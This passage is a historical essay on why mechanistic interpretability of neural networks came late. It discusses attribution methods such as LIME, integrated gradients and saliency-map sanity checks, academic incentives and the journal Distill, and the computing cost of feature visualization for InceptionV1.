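Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method that does not look inside the network at all. LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", explains the label of a photograph as follows:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Grey out a random selection of patches, record the network's output, and repeat this many times.
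3. Fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which patches are visible, using only a limited number of patches.
4. Show the patches with positive weights.

The fit minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f(z) is the network's output for an altered photograph z, g(z) is the formula's prediction, and π(z) is larger when z is more like the original. Explaining one prediction from Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

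The formula may not show how the patches work together. Suppose a network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 when the wheels and windows are both visible, and 0.1 otherwise. If the four combinations of visible and hidden patches count equally, the best linear formula starts at −0.1 and adds 0.4 for each visible patch. It predicts 0.7 when both are visible and 0.3 when only one is. A reader would learn that both patches matter, but not that the probability is high only when both are visible. Ribeiro and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested measuring how well the formula fits. They also pointed out that no set of patches can explain a network that labels sepia photographs "retro".

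LIME uses only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works on any classifier, including those without neurons, but researchers cannot use it to learn what a network's neurons do.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, began with a flaw in using the gradient to measure an input's importance. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives x no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0.

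Their solution was to compare the image x with a baseline x′, usually a black image, and add up the gradients on the straight line between them. The attribution for pixel i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The attributions for all pixels always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that the paper calls completeness. In practice, between 20 and 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

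Sundararajan and colleagues chose integrated gradients by laying down axioms, one of which rules out an account of mechanism. It requires two networks that give the same output for every input to receive the same attributions, however different they are inside. For example, two small networks can both output the brighter of two pixels, the first by computing x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and the second by computing x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 2, the first adds 2 and 3 while the second adds 5 and 0. With a black baseline, integrated gradients give 5 to the first pixel and 0 to the second in both networks. But deleting the ReLU neuron reduces the first network's output from 5 to 2 and leaves the second's unchanged. Anyone who understood the circuits could predict this difference, which the attributions don't show.

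The axiom makes sense for the question Sundararajan and colleagues were asking. They describe the purpose of attribution research as understanding a network's input-output behaviour, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that they had not addressed the logic the network uses. This is the most direct evidence for the view that research had a different goal, because it comes from people who were pursuing that goal.

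Even the question of how to divide credit among inputs may have no single correct answer. If a network outputs the smaller of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. A method from economics, which averages over every order in which the inputs could be switched on, gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They argued that integrated gradients are unique within a certain class of methods, but other researchers found counterexamples to their claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, later established uniqueness under other sets of axioms.

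### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

In October 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random numbers in 17 stages, working back from the output to the input and comparing the maps with the originals along the way. A map that explains the trained network should soon look completely different.

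In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures, so its maps should not resemble those of a properly trained one. They reported this test for small networks trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

| Map | With random weights | After training on shuffled labels |
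|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Changes a lot |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Integrated gradients; gradient times input | Keeps the outline of the object, but the signs are scrambled | Keeps the outline, but many signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes somewhat, but still highlights most of the digit |

Guided Grad-CAM also hardly changed when the weights were random, although plain Grad-CAM did.

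Integrated gradients gave a mixed result because they roughly multiply each pixel by a gradient, and the pixels stay the same when the weights change. For a row of four pixels with values 0, 0, 9, 8, gradients of 2, −1, 1, −2 give products of 0, 0, 9, −16, and random gradients of −1, 3, −2, 1 give 0, 0, −18, 8. Both maps highlight the last two pixels, but with opposite signs. Many saliency maps show absolute values, so a reader would not see that difference.

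Adebayo and colleagues also explained why a network with random weights can seem to pick out objects. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby positions are active. These positions all behave alike in a uniform area, but the pattern of active positions changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map whatever the weights are. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no network or training, produced pictures strikingly similar to those from guided backpropagation.

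A network with random weights has not learned to detect wheels or dogs' heads, so a map that looks the same for this network as for the trained one cannot contain information about how the trained one detects them. But a map can depend on the weights without revealing how they work together, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, treats the tests as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

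The tests probably came too late to turn anyone towards circuits, since Olah's first attempts also date from 2018.

### How researchers evaluate the maps now

An older way to test a saliency map was to alter the pixels it ranks highest and see whether the network's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the score might fall because the network had never seen such damaged images. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes a remedy that Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018, which is to remove the highest-ranked pixels from the training images and train a new classifier on what is left. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the map found informative pixels. The maps in the 2020 paper passed both this test and the random-weights test. However, retraining shows which pixels are useful to a new classifier, and the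 original one may have used them differently or not at all.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two methods fully passed the checks of Adebayo and colleagues. It also notes that numerical measures sometimes detected changes in maps that looked much the same, so whether a method passes can depend on how a researcher measures similarity.

No later test has displaced these checks. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still checks its maps by randomising a vision transformer's layers one after another. Randomising layers barely changes the maps from guided backpropagation, but it does change gradient maps and Grad-CAM. Critics sometimes overstate this result. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) apply it to saliency maps in general and list them among the failed attempts to reverse engineer AI. That label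 is also odd because at least one of the methods, integrated gradients, was designed to ignore a network's internal design. The 2026 ratings in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* showed that the problem of evaluation extends beyond saliency maps.

### What drew researchers to attribution

The researchers gave the demand for trustworthy products as a motive in their papers. Ribeiro and colleagues opened by arguing that people will not use a model or prediction they do not trust, and gave the example of a doctor deciding whether to act on a diagnosis. Selvaraju and colleagues also wanted to build trust, and subtitled a shorter paper, *Grad-CAM* (2016), "Why did you say that?" When they tested their visual explanations on untrained users, the users could tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both made the same predictions.

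The same team mentions as a limitation that activation maximisation and related methods visualise a model overall rather than its predictions for specific images. That is an advantage for somebody who wants to understand circuits, but a user who has just received a surprising answer wants an explanation of that answer.

Researchers could also score attribution methods by their error rate at localising objects. In the localisation contest, Zhou and colleagues reached an error rate of 37.1%, down from 46.4% for Simonyan and colleagues and close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained on bounding boxes. Selvaraju and colleagues then reported a slightly lower error than class activation maps on one measure, 56.5% against 57.2%, and a slightly higher one on another. Nobody had a comparable measure of how well a circuit explanation worked. None of these researchers cites the scores as a reason for choosing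 attribution, but the scores let them show progress in a way that other researchers would recognise.

Government money came later. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) is a call for proposals issued on 10 August by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. It aims to help end users, such as intelligence analysts, who depend on an AI system's decisions and need to know the reasons for them. It lists LIME and deconvolutional networks among the promising beginnings.

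Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, report that the programme began in May 2017 and was to run for four years, with 11 teams developing systems and one studying the psychology of explanation. Budget figures are scarce, but Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, put one team's four-year contract at close to $8 million. At that rate, all 12 teams would have received just under $100 million in total, but the other contracts may have been smaller.

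DARPA's criteria did not favour research on circuits. Gunning and Aha wrote of early rule-based systems that "simply summarizing the inner workings of a system does not yield a sufficient explanation". They wanted experiments to measure whether explanations improved users' satisfaction, understanding, performance and trust. A complete account of how ten neurons detect curves would probably have scored poorly in such an experiment.

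Even so, the programme explains little of the delay, because it started four and a half years after AlexNet and only about a year before Olah's first attempts. It also funded research on the inside of networks. A team led by Raytheon BBN, which also used Grad-CAM, matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could list both as reasons for labelling an object a bicycle. Another team, led by Charles River Analytics, looked for concepts in a network's internal representation and tested how they affected its behaviour. A researcher with DARPA money could therefore have come quite close to studying circuits.

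The evidence that European law influenced the research is even weaker. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation was adopted in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018. Adebayo and colleagues write that explanations might help satisfy regulatory requirements, and cite a 2016 paper by Goodman and Flaxman on European rules and a "right to explanation". This shows that researchers knew of the argument, but not that it changed what they worked on. Gradient maps, guided backpropagation, class activation maps and LIME all appeared before the EU adopted the regulation.

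### How much effort attribution took up

Nobody appears to have published a count of interpretability papers by method for these years. The claim that most research went into attribution is therefore based on the impressions of people in the field and the fame of a few papers.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues cite 14 papers as contributions to saliency methods, and 11 of those date from 2016 to 2018. Their list is not a survey, and it leaves out class activation maps. But if it is at all representative, there was little attribution research to divert anyone before 2016. The diversion could help explain why nobody traced circuits in 2016 and 2017, but it does little to explain the first three years after AlexNet.

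Diverted effort also matters only if it would otherwise have gone into circuits. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted LIME to work on any classifier and had no special interest in neural networks, so without it they would probably have worked on some other tool for users. Researchers who already studied neurons, such as Zeiler, Yosinski, Zhou and Bau, were the most likely to trace circuits, and they did not spend all their time on attribution. *Zoom In* had only six authors, so the field could have produced a similar team without giving up many saliency papers.

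The view is more convincing when it covers interpretability research in general, as Olah's remark did, including the work on naming neurons. Researchers asked which pixels mattered and what each neuron responded to, but hardly anyone asked how the weights turned one layer's features into the next. Bau's explanation, in the 2024 history, is that open-ended exploration of a finished system was foreign to the way computer scientists usually approached problems. On this account, few computer scientists had an interest in mechanism for attribution to crowd out.

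### Attribution as a tool for studying circuits

Attribution is also useful in its own right. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism category. Anyone deciding whether to use this classifier needed to know that, and describing its internal calculations would have been a slow way to find out.

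The Circuits team also used attribution, from one layer to the layer before, to check that neuron 379 responds to the curved rims of clocks and not to clocks as such. Working across a single layer avoids most of the difficulties above, because a neuron's pre-activation is a weighted sum of its inputs plus the constant b. The gradient with respect to each input is the weight, so gradient times input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same answer, and the contributions add up exactly to the pre-activation minus b. The methods can disagree when researchers carry the calculation back through many ReLU steps to the pixels.

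Simonyan and colleagues already had the necessary mathematics in 2013. The Circuits team stopped at the previous layer, whose neurons they could name, and then examined only the weights, which are the same for every photograph.

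## The view that people and career rewards set the pace

On this view, the first explanation came late because very few people were looking for circuits. The mathematics was of little use until somebody was willing to spend months applying it to one network, and for most researchers that would have been a poor career move. Machine learning rewarded people whose programs scored higher than earlier programs, and work on circuits produced no score to compare.

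People in the field gave fairly good testimony that credit went to other kinds of work, but they were describing how their field operated. The claim that a different reward system would have produced a readable circuit before 2020 is an inference from that testimony.

### What earned credit

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) summarises a long exchange with Olah about the purpose of interpretability. By this account, machine learning researchers earned credit through conference papers, which reviewers judged mainly on whether they set a new benchmark record or, more rarely, proved a theorem. Hiring, promotion and tenure all depended on such papers. Hubinger warns that the post is an interpretation of Olah's beliefs and may not match them exactly.

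Olah wanted a field in which many researchers simply described what networks contain, for example by cataloguing the circuits that recur across them. A catalogue doesn't set a benchmark record, so anyone who compiled one in 2015 would probably have had trouble getting a job based on it.

Greydanus, in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, describes the same pressure from an author's side. It was hard to publish a deep learning paper without a table of state-of-the-art results, and most researchers wrote more than one paper a year. Greydanus was writing about an article for Distill and later helped draft the journal's farewell, so this account also comes from Olah's circle.

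Habit may have mattered as well as rewards. Bau thinks computer scientists were not used to open-ended exploration, but the evidence for this is mixed. Olah and colleagues saw some researchers studying networks as natural scientists study organisms, and saw more of them in the early years of interpretability than in 2020. Nautilus quotes Yosinski as wanting to understand deep networks "in the way we understand animals", and describes other computer scientists who borrowed methods from biology. So some people were willing to explore during the years when most of the delay built up. Olah and colleagues suggest that this approach later declined partly because it is very hard to say anything reliably true about a whole network, a reason unrelated to careers.

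### Microscopes and telescopes

Olah and colleagues had the impression that interpretability researchers feared their own work looked too qualitative. The team answered that fear with the story of how the microscope sat idle for fifty years, since the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result.

The comparison is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about what set the pace. It shows that a good instrument can go largely unused for decades, but not why. Low prestige could explain this, but so could poor lenses or a lack of interesting questions.

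The telescope had a very different history, which Bau recounts in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). A Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a spyglass in October 1608. Galileo heard of the device in June 1609, built one within days, and was sketching the moon by the end of the year. The Venetian Senate doubled his salary because the telescope showed ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, but nobody had offered a reward for pointing it at the sky, and there was no practical reason to do so. When a reader objected that this account made Galileo sound idly curious, Bau added that Galileo already cared about whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

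Bau told the story to defend curiosity-driven research. It suggests that a person with a strong question and an employer who pays for related work can make up for missing rewards, though one astronomer's case is weak evidence about research on neural networks. Olah was in roughly that position at Google from the mid-2010s, which makes it harder to blame the reward system for what he did or didn't try.

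### How many people, and how many hours

Very few people did the work. Olah began alone in 2018 and built several of the tools. Gabriel Goh then explained several more neurons and found the first recurring pattern, in which neurons use negative weights to become more specialised. After that, Cammarata traced larger and deeper circuits and studied the curve detectors in detail, while Ludwig Schubert analysed the high-low frequency detectors. Michael Petrov and Shan Carter worked on the software, with help from Schubert and Cammarata.

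The group also opened a chat channel that anyone could join. Olah gave its size in the 2020 slides, and Distill lists everyone who took part in the published series.

| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Making the first attempts to explain InceptionV1's neurons by their weights, 2018 | 1 |
| Authors of *Zoom In*, March 2020 | 6 |
| Participants in the whole series of nine articles | 9 |
| Researchers with circuits projects, mid-2020 | about 10, at several institutions |
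| Active participants in the channel, mid-2020 | about 20 |
| Members of the channel, mid-2020 | over 300 |

Only about one member in thirty was doing research, although newcomers could ask for a small starter project. Joining a chat channel takes little effort, so the 300 members may have been only mildly curious. Still, lack of interest was probably not why the number of researchers stayed at ten after *Zoom In* appeared.

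Olah and colleagues write that they spent "thousands of hours" studying individual neurons, which is about what one would expect from a rough calculation. If a researcher spent 20 minutes on each of the 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, enough to look at some photographs and an optimised image and write down a guess, the work would take about 3,300 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, one person could finish in under two years. The five people on Olah's team at OpenAI in mid-2020 could have done it in about four months.

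The real work went more slowly. If "thousands of hours" means 3,000, that is an hour for each of the 3,000 or so neurons that the team understood by mid-2020, and the full network would take one person five years. (The true figure per neuron could be lower, because some of the time must have gone into neurons that the team never managed to understand.)

Building a case that would convince a sceptic takes far longer than writing down a guess. The team spent months on the ten curve detectors. If that was three months of one person's time, or about 500 hours, each neuron took 50 hours. At that rate, the whole network would take 250 working years.

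But the first readable circuit didn't require explaining the whole network. Even on the slow estimate, studying one family of neurons took a few hundred hours, and a doctoral student could have found that much time within a year. The measurements were also quick, though making sense of them is the hard part. Bau told the podcaster Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that neuroscientists can need five years to look at a handful of neurons in an animal, while a computer scientist can look at billions of signals in minutes.

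So most of the delay came before the work started. This counts against any version of the view in which the field had too few people to finish a large job. Career rewards could still have affected who started.

### Why so few people might have meant a late start

Career rewards could have delayed the start by making the first year or two of work look too risky. A student who spent 3,300 hours naming neurons would have given up at least two conference papers, going by Greydanus's remark about the usual rate. The student would then have had only a list of guesses, with no assurance that the weights would make sense. Even Olah and colleagues expected the weights to be a mess. A student who studied only one family of neurons, such as curve detectors, would have lost much less time but would still have had to find somewhere to publish the work.

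The number of people also affects how soon someone happens on the right approach. Suppose each person free to study how networks work has a one in four chance each year of trying to explain neurons by their weights. One person would take four years on average to try it. If five people choose independently, the chance that at least one tries it in a given year is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, and the average wait falls to about 1.3 years.

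The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that researchers work independently. Researchers in one small field read the same papers and share the same doubts, so five of them may explore little more than one would. By 2017, more than five people had published on individual neurons, including Zeiler, Fergus, Yosinski, Zhou and Bau, but none is known to have traced a circuit between hidden layers of a large network. Either the yearly chance was much lower than one in four, or they all had the same reasons not to try.

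Olah's own history is the most useful evidence here. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 interview, he said he had worked on interpretability for about seven years, on and off. So he began around 2014, four years before the first attempts to read the weights. In between, he tried to understand networks through topology, studying how their layers bend the data, but this worked only for the most trivial networks. He also tried compressing a layer's activations into fewer dimensions, which did not work very well either. Then he settled on what he called an "almost stupidly simple approach", working out what each neuron does and how the neurons connect.

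During those years Olah had unusual freedom. He had no university degree and was not seeking tenure. In 2012 he had received a $100,000 fellowship for young people who go straight into research or business, and he later spent four years at Google Brain, the company's AI research group. Academic rewards had little influence on him, yet he still took about four years to reach circuits. Those rewards may explain why more people weren't in his position, but they don't explain why he started on circuits in 2018 rather than 2014.

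He also recalled that at first only "a pretty small set of people" were interested in these questions. He found this strange. He said that if somebody had found an unknown program on the internet in 2012 that could do what neural networks do, everybody would have rushed to reverse engineer it.

### Whether skill was the scarce input

Even a short job can wait a long time if only a few people can do it. Studying circuits took an unusual mix of skills. Somebody had to train or adapt networks, write software to display thousands of neurons and weights, design pictures people could read, and judge claims about neurons by standards that machine learning did not have.

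Hubinger's account suggests that Olah thought it was easier to recruit people who already had the last of these than to teach it. He planned to enlarge the field by persuading machine learning researchers to switch and by recruiting neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already study pathways in brains and cells. Their habits of judging evidence might be as useful as a background in machine learning. He expected them to find funding, much easier experiments and plenty of undiscovered results to publish.

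A shortage of skilled people plausibly set the pace after 2018, when the team was deciding how to prove its claims and took advice from neuroscientists, but it is a less plausible explanation for the start. Yosinski, Bau, Zhou and their colleagues had software to display or label neurons by 2017, and could surely have printed the weights between two neurons they had already named. If they lacked anything, it was a reason to expect those weights to be understandable.

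### Distill's attempt to change the rewards

Olah complained about how academic credit worked, and he also tried to change it. He and others formally launched the journal Distill in 2017, after running it informally for several months. Hubinger calls it an "adapter", since authors would publish explanations, visualisations and close studies of trained networks in a form that universities could count as ordinary journal articles. Articles went through peer review, appeared in Google Scholar and had the permanent identifiers that libraries use.

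In its guidelines, Distill invited authors to submit new results, explanations and reviews of existing research, commentary, and resources such as datasets and tools. Reviewers asked whether an article advanced the discussion among researchers, communicated outstandingly well, and was honest about its weaknesses, but it did not have to beat an existing score.

According to Distill's guidelines, writing and illustrating an article often took more than 100 hours. Greydanus estimated that an article took twice as long as a conference paper to go from idea to final draft, and twice as long to review. Distill also refused articles that were substantially the same as something formally published elsewhere. This was normal for a journal, but it meant that a young researcher could not publish a study in Distill and also get credit for a conference paper on the same material.

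In August 2018, Distill (2018) reported over a million readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. That average would have put it in the top 2% of indexed journals, though the editors conceded that the comparison favored a journal that published so little. Distill had published 12 papers, and the editors attributed the low number to how few people wanted to write this way. The editors were also short of time, because they were volunteers with other jobs and coaching authors could take 20 to 80 hours per article. They stopped offering this help as a matter of policy.

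In the same update, the editors worried that their high standards might encourage authors to hold back early results until they were mature. Olah made his first attempts to read InceptionV1's weights that year, but Distill published nothing about them until 2020. The journal was meant to encourage such research, but its standards could have slowed publication, though there is no statement that they did.

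For Circuits, Distill tried a looser format called a thread, a series of short articles and comments at an earlier stage than a full paper. Existing contributors decided which articles to add, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. A study of ten neurons could therefore appear without satisfying a conference reviewer who expected a table of scores. The arrangement made the articles less useful as academic credentials, because a group that included the journal's founder was largely admitting its own work. Critics had already accused Distill of being a vehicle for its editors, and the editors had held back several of their own articles to avoid that impression.

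The journal Distill stopped accepting submissions on 2 July 2021 and announced a one-year hiatus (Distill, 2021), which became indefinite. Several volunteers had burned out. Some early articles had each taken the editors more than 50 hours, about as long as it takes to write a short article. The editors had also found it painful to mentor authors whose work they might then have to reject.

They had also stopped believing in the plan, because they now thought that liberal institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, while conservative ones ignored unconventional work even in a journal. They concluded that the main bottleneck had been the effort each article took and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, Oderinwale (2025) similarly describes each article as needing a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a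 web developer. Oderinwale found no successor to the journal and expects such platforms to attract mainly people outside universities unless academic incentives change.

Distill's history counts against the idea that researchers were ready to study circuits and only lacked a place to publish. The journal opened in 2017, and hardly anyone outside Olah's group submitted work on circuits. This doesn't show that career rewards are unimportant, because by the editors' own account Distill failed to change them at the institutions that mattered most. The editors were also explaining why there were so few beautifully illustrated articles, which is a different question from why so few people were reading weights.

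### Recognition and salaries that did exist

Some work on the insides of networks was rewarded. Zeiler and Fergus used their pictures of neurons to find a record-setting ImageNet classifier in 2013, an example Potts (2025) cites in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* to answer the charge that interpretability never improves anything. Anyone entering the field after that could see that looking inside a network might lead to a well-regarded paper.

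The example also fits Hubinger's claim that the field rewarded records, since Zeiler and Fergus had one to report. Their success gave others a reason to look inside a network long enough to find and fix a flaw, but not to keep going until they understood how it detects curves, which would not have improved anyone's accuracy. Potts still advises interpretability researchers to show more concrete improvements to models if they want to meet less scepticism.

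People could also build careers by studying single neurons, without setting accuracy records. Bau's best-known early work scored neurons against labelled concepts, and he is now an assistant professor at Northeastern University. That work did give each network a score that reviewers could compare. Tracing connections between the neurons he had already labelled would have been a modest extension, and it seems very unlikely to have ruined his prospects.

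Google employed Olah and Mordvintsev while they developed the images that made neurons easier to name, and OpenAI paid for the Circuits work itself, though neither company needed an explanation of curve detectors. Their support shows that a few people could get paid for this research by the second half of the 2010s. Consistent with this, *Zoom In* had six authors, all at a company and none at a university. But such jobs weren't necessarily easy to get. A student who wanted one would have needed a publication record first, which usually meant conference papers.

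The view therefore best explains why the group was so small. It plausibly explains part of the delay before 2018, because with more people, someone would have been more likely to try studying the weights. But the people already in the group had salaries, skills and neurons they had already named, so their delay needs another explanation.

### How many people work on interpretability now

No worldwide headcount seems to exist, but the field has clearly grown. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reviews the study of networks' internal mechanisms, now called mechanistic interpretability. It has 29 authors, who list 19 companies, universities and other organisations, while *Zoom In* had six authors at one company. An author list is a poor measure of a field because it leaves out everyone who wasn't invited, including Olah, but this one does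 show that the work no longer depends on one team. By July 2025 Google DeepMind had its own mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, whom Wiblin interviewed that month.

The field grew without full academic respect. Potts wrote in August 2025 that everyone in it was used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. Researchers kept joining anyway, so low prestige cannot be enough to keep a field small once there are jobs in it. Many of those jobs exist because companies and non-profits hope that interpretability will make AI safer, and there was far less money for that purpose in 2014.

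The new employers also have preferences. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully, by splitting them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, the team had moved substantially towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Bau had given his talk about Galileo a year earlier, at a workshop where the organisers asked him to respond to Nanda's similar call for "pragmatic interpretability". He thought researchers should keep asking how networks think even if nobody had a practical use for the answer.

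## The view that computing power and software set the pace

Even a researcher with a salary and a reason to study circuits needed a trained network, a graphics card to run it on and software to display its internals. A shortage of any of these might have delayed the research. Nobody seems to have argued in print that this is why understanding circuits took until 2020, so the argument here is a reconstruction from remarks about hardware and tools.

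### Why hardware might have mattered

Slow hardware had already held back convolutional networks once. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that applying such networks to large photographs had taken too much computation before graphics cards became fast enough. Memory and training time still limited the size of AlexNet. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, Zeiler and Fergus then needed 12 days on one card to train their network. A group with one or two cards may have had to choose between training a better network and studying an old one.

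Computing power became much more plentiful over the following years. OpenAI found that the amount used in the largest training runs grew roughly tenfold each year. Training also became more efficient. Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that reaching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times fewer operations in 2019 than in 2012. The Circuits team made some use of the added computing power, since the author notes to *Curve Circuits* credit Ludwig Schubert with distributed infrastructure, which spreads a job over many machines, for many of the experiments.

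But a researcher who wants to explain one network has to train it only once, or not at all if somebody else already has. The view therefore depends on how much computing power it takes to study a trained network.

### The cost of an image for every neuron

The most expensive routine step is probably feature visualization, because each image takes hundreds of passes through the network. Nobody appears to have published the cost of doing this for all of InceptionV1, so the estimate that follows is an original one, built from published figures. The number of operations is

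neurons × steps × (forward pass + backward pass)

Szegedy and colleagues report that a forward pass through InceptionV1 takes 1.5 billion multiply-adds, and the figures for the individual layers add up to the same total. Each multiply-add is two operations, so a forward pass takes 3 billion operations. OpenAI counts a backward pass in training as twice the work of a forward pass. About half of that work goes into gradients for the weights, which visualization doesn't need because the weights stay fixed, so the backward pass to the image takes about another 3 billion operations.

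Lucid's tutorial uses 512 steps by default. For the number of neurons, the usual figure of 10,000 is on the generous side. The layer sizes in the InceptionV1 paper add up to about 7,300 hidden neurons, and the rest are probably output neurons and side branches used only in training. The total is

10,000 × 512 × (3 billion + 3 billion) ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ operations

The GTX 580, the card used to train AlexNet, has a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator*. Programs never reach the peak. OpenAI counted about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in AlexNet's training, which ran for five and a half days on two cards, so the cards averaged 31% of their peak speed. At 30%, one card would produce an image for every neuron in about 18 hours, using less than a tenth of the computation needed to train AlexNet.

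The images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560 steps each, five times as many, and some neurons had four images to show different things they respond to. The table includes these versions, which take more computation.

| Version | Operations | Time on one GTX 580 | Compared with training AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 steps, one image per neuron | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 18 hours | 7% |
| 2,560 steps, one image per neuron | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ | 90 hours | 33% |
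| 2,560 steps, four images per neuron | 6.1 × 10¹⁷ | 15 days | 130% |

The weakest input is the assumption that a GTX 580 runs at 30% of its peak speed. BVLC, the Berkeley group that developed the software package Caffe, timed its copy of InceptionV1 on a K40c, which has more than two and a half times the peak speed of a GTX 580. A forward and backward pass over 128 images took 1.69 seconds. At that rate, the version in the table that needs the least computation would take about 19 hours, slightly longer than the 18 hours estimated for the slower GTX 580. Part of the reason may be that the test included gradients for the weights, but even the forward pass ran at only about 16% of peak. If a GTX 580 also reached only 16%, the 18 hours would become about 33, and the version that needs the most computation would take four weeks.

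Other simplifications make the estimate too high. Examples in Lucid's tutorial use images 128 pixels wide instead of 224, which cuts the number of operations to about a third. A neuron in layer 3b depends only on the layers up to 3b, which account for 55% of the network's operations.

Memory was not an obstacle either. InceptionV1 has about 6.8 million weights, which take up 27 megabytes at four bytes each, and a GTX 580 graphics card has 3 gigabytes. Szegedy and colleagues named memory as the main limit on training the network with a few graphics cards, but training holds in memory the intermediate results for many images at a time, whereas a visualization program can work on a few.

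### What the estimate leaves out

Researchers had to develop the methods before they could apply them to every neuron, and many attempts failed. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, tried 300 combinations of settings. Testing each combination on 100 neurons of InceptionV1 would have meant 30,000 images, three times as many as in the basic estimate, or 54 hours on one card. In a year, one card could produce the basic set of 10,000 images hundreds of times, even at the slower speed, which leaves time for many failed attempts.

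The estimate also omits the search for photographs that strongly activate each neuron. One forward pass gives the activations of all the neurons, so a search through ImageNet's 1.2 million training pictures takes 3.6 × 10¹⁵ operations, which adds about 12%. Microscope, a collection of neuron images that OpenAI released in April 2020, also includes plots of how neurons respond to synthetic images, as InfoQ (2020) reported. These plots take little computation, since a GTX 580 could run InceptionV1 on 10,000 drawn curves in about a minute.

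A GTX 580 would need six or seven seconds to generate an image with 512 steps and about half a minute for one with 2,560. That is slow for an interactive tool, where a person waits for each image, but a group can generate the images in advance.

Calculating the weights between two layers takes very little computation. The curve detectors are among 96 neurons in layer 3b that use 5x5 grids. Multiplying out the weights that connect all 96 to layer 3a takes about 20 million multiply-adds, around 1/75 of the computation needed to classify one photograph. Nobody took this step for a large network before 2018, though it required by far the least computation of any step.

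OpenAI used more computing time than these figures might suggest. In its post on Microscope, OpenAI wrote that visualizing networks systematically can take "hundreds of GPU hours". If that means 300 hours on a card five times as fast as a GTX 580, the older card would need about two months. But tracing one circuit did not require a collection as large as Microscope, which covers eight or nine networks (the post gives both numbers) and several techniques. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* put its size at millions of images.

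### Researchers who thought a little was enough

People close to the Circuits work said that much interpretability research could be done without large amounts of computing power. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger presents interpretability as a way for researchers without much computing power to stay relevant when only a few laboratories can train the largest models. Amodei wrote in 2025 that academics could study many parts of the subject "without needing huge computational resources". OpenAI wrote in its post on Microscope that interpretability needed little computing power compared with other areas of machine learning.

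All three were trying to attract people to the field, which gave them a reason to make it sound accessible. They also wrote between 2019 and 2025, when a modest amount of computing power was far more than it had been in 2012. But Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013), who were outside this group, reported in *DeCAF* that they ran a copy of AlexNet at about 40 images a second on an ordinary eight-core computer without a graphics card. At that speed, recording every neuron's response to the whole ImageNet training set would take a little over eight hours.

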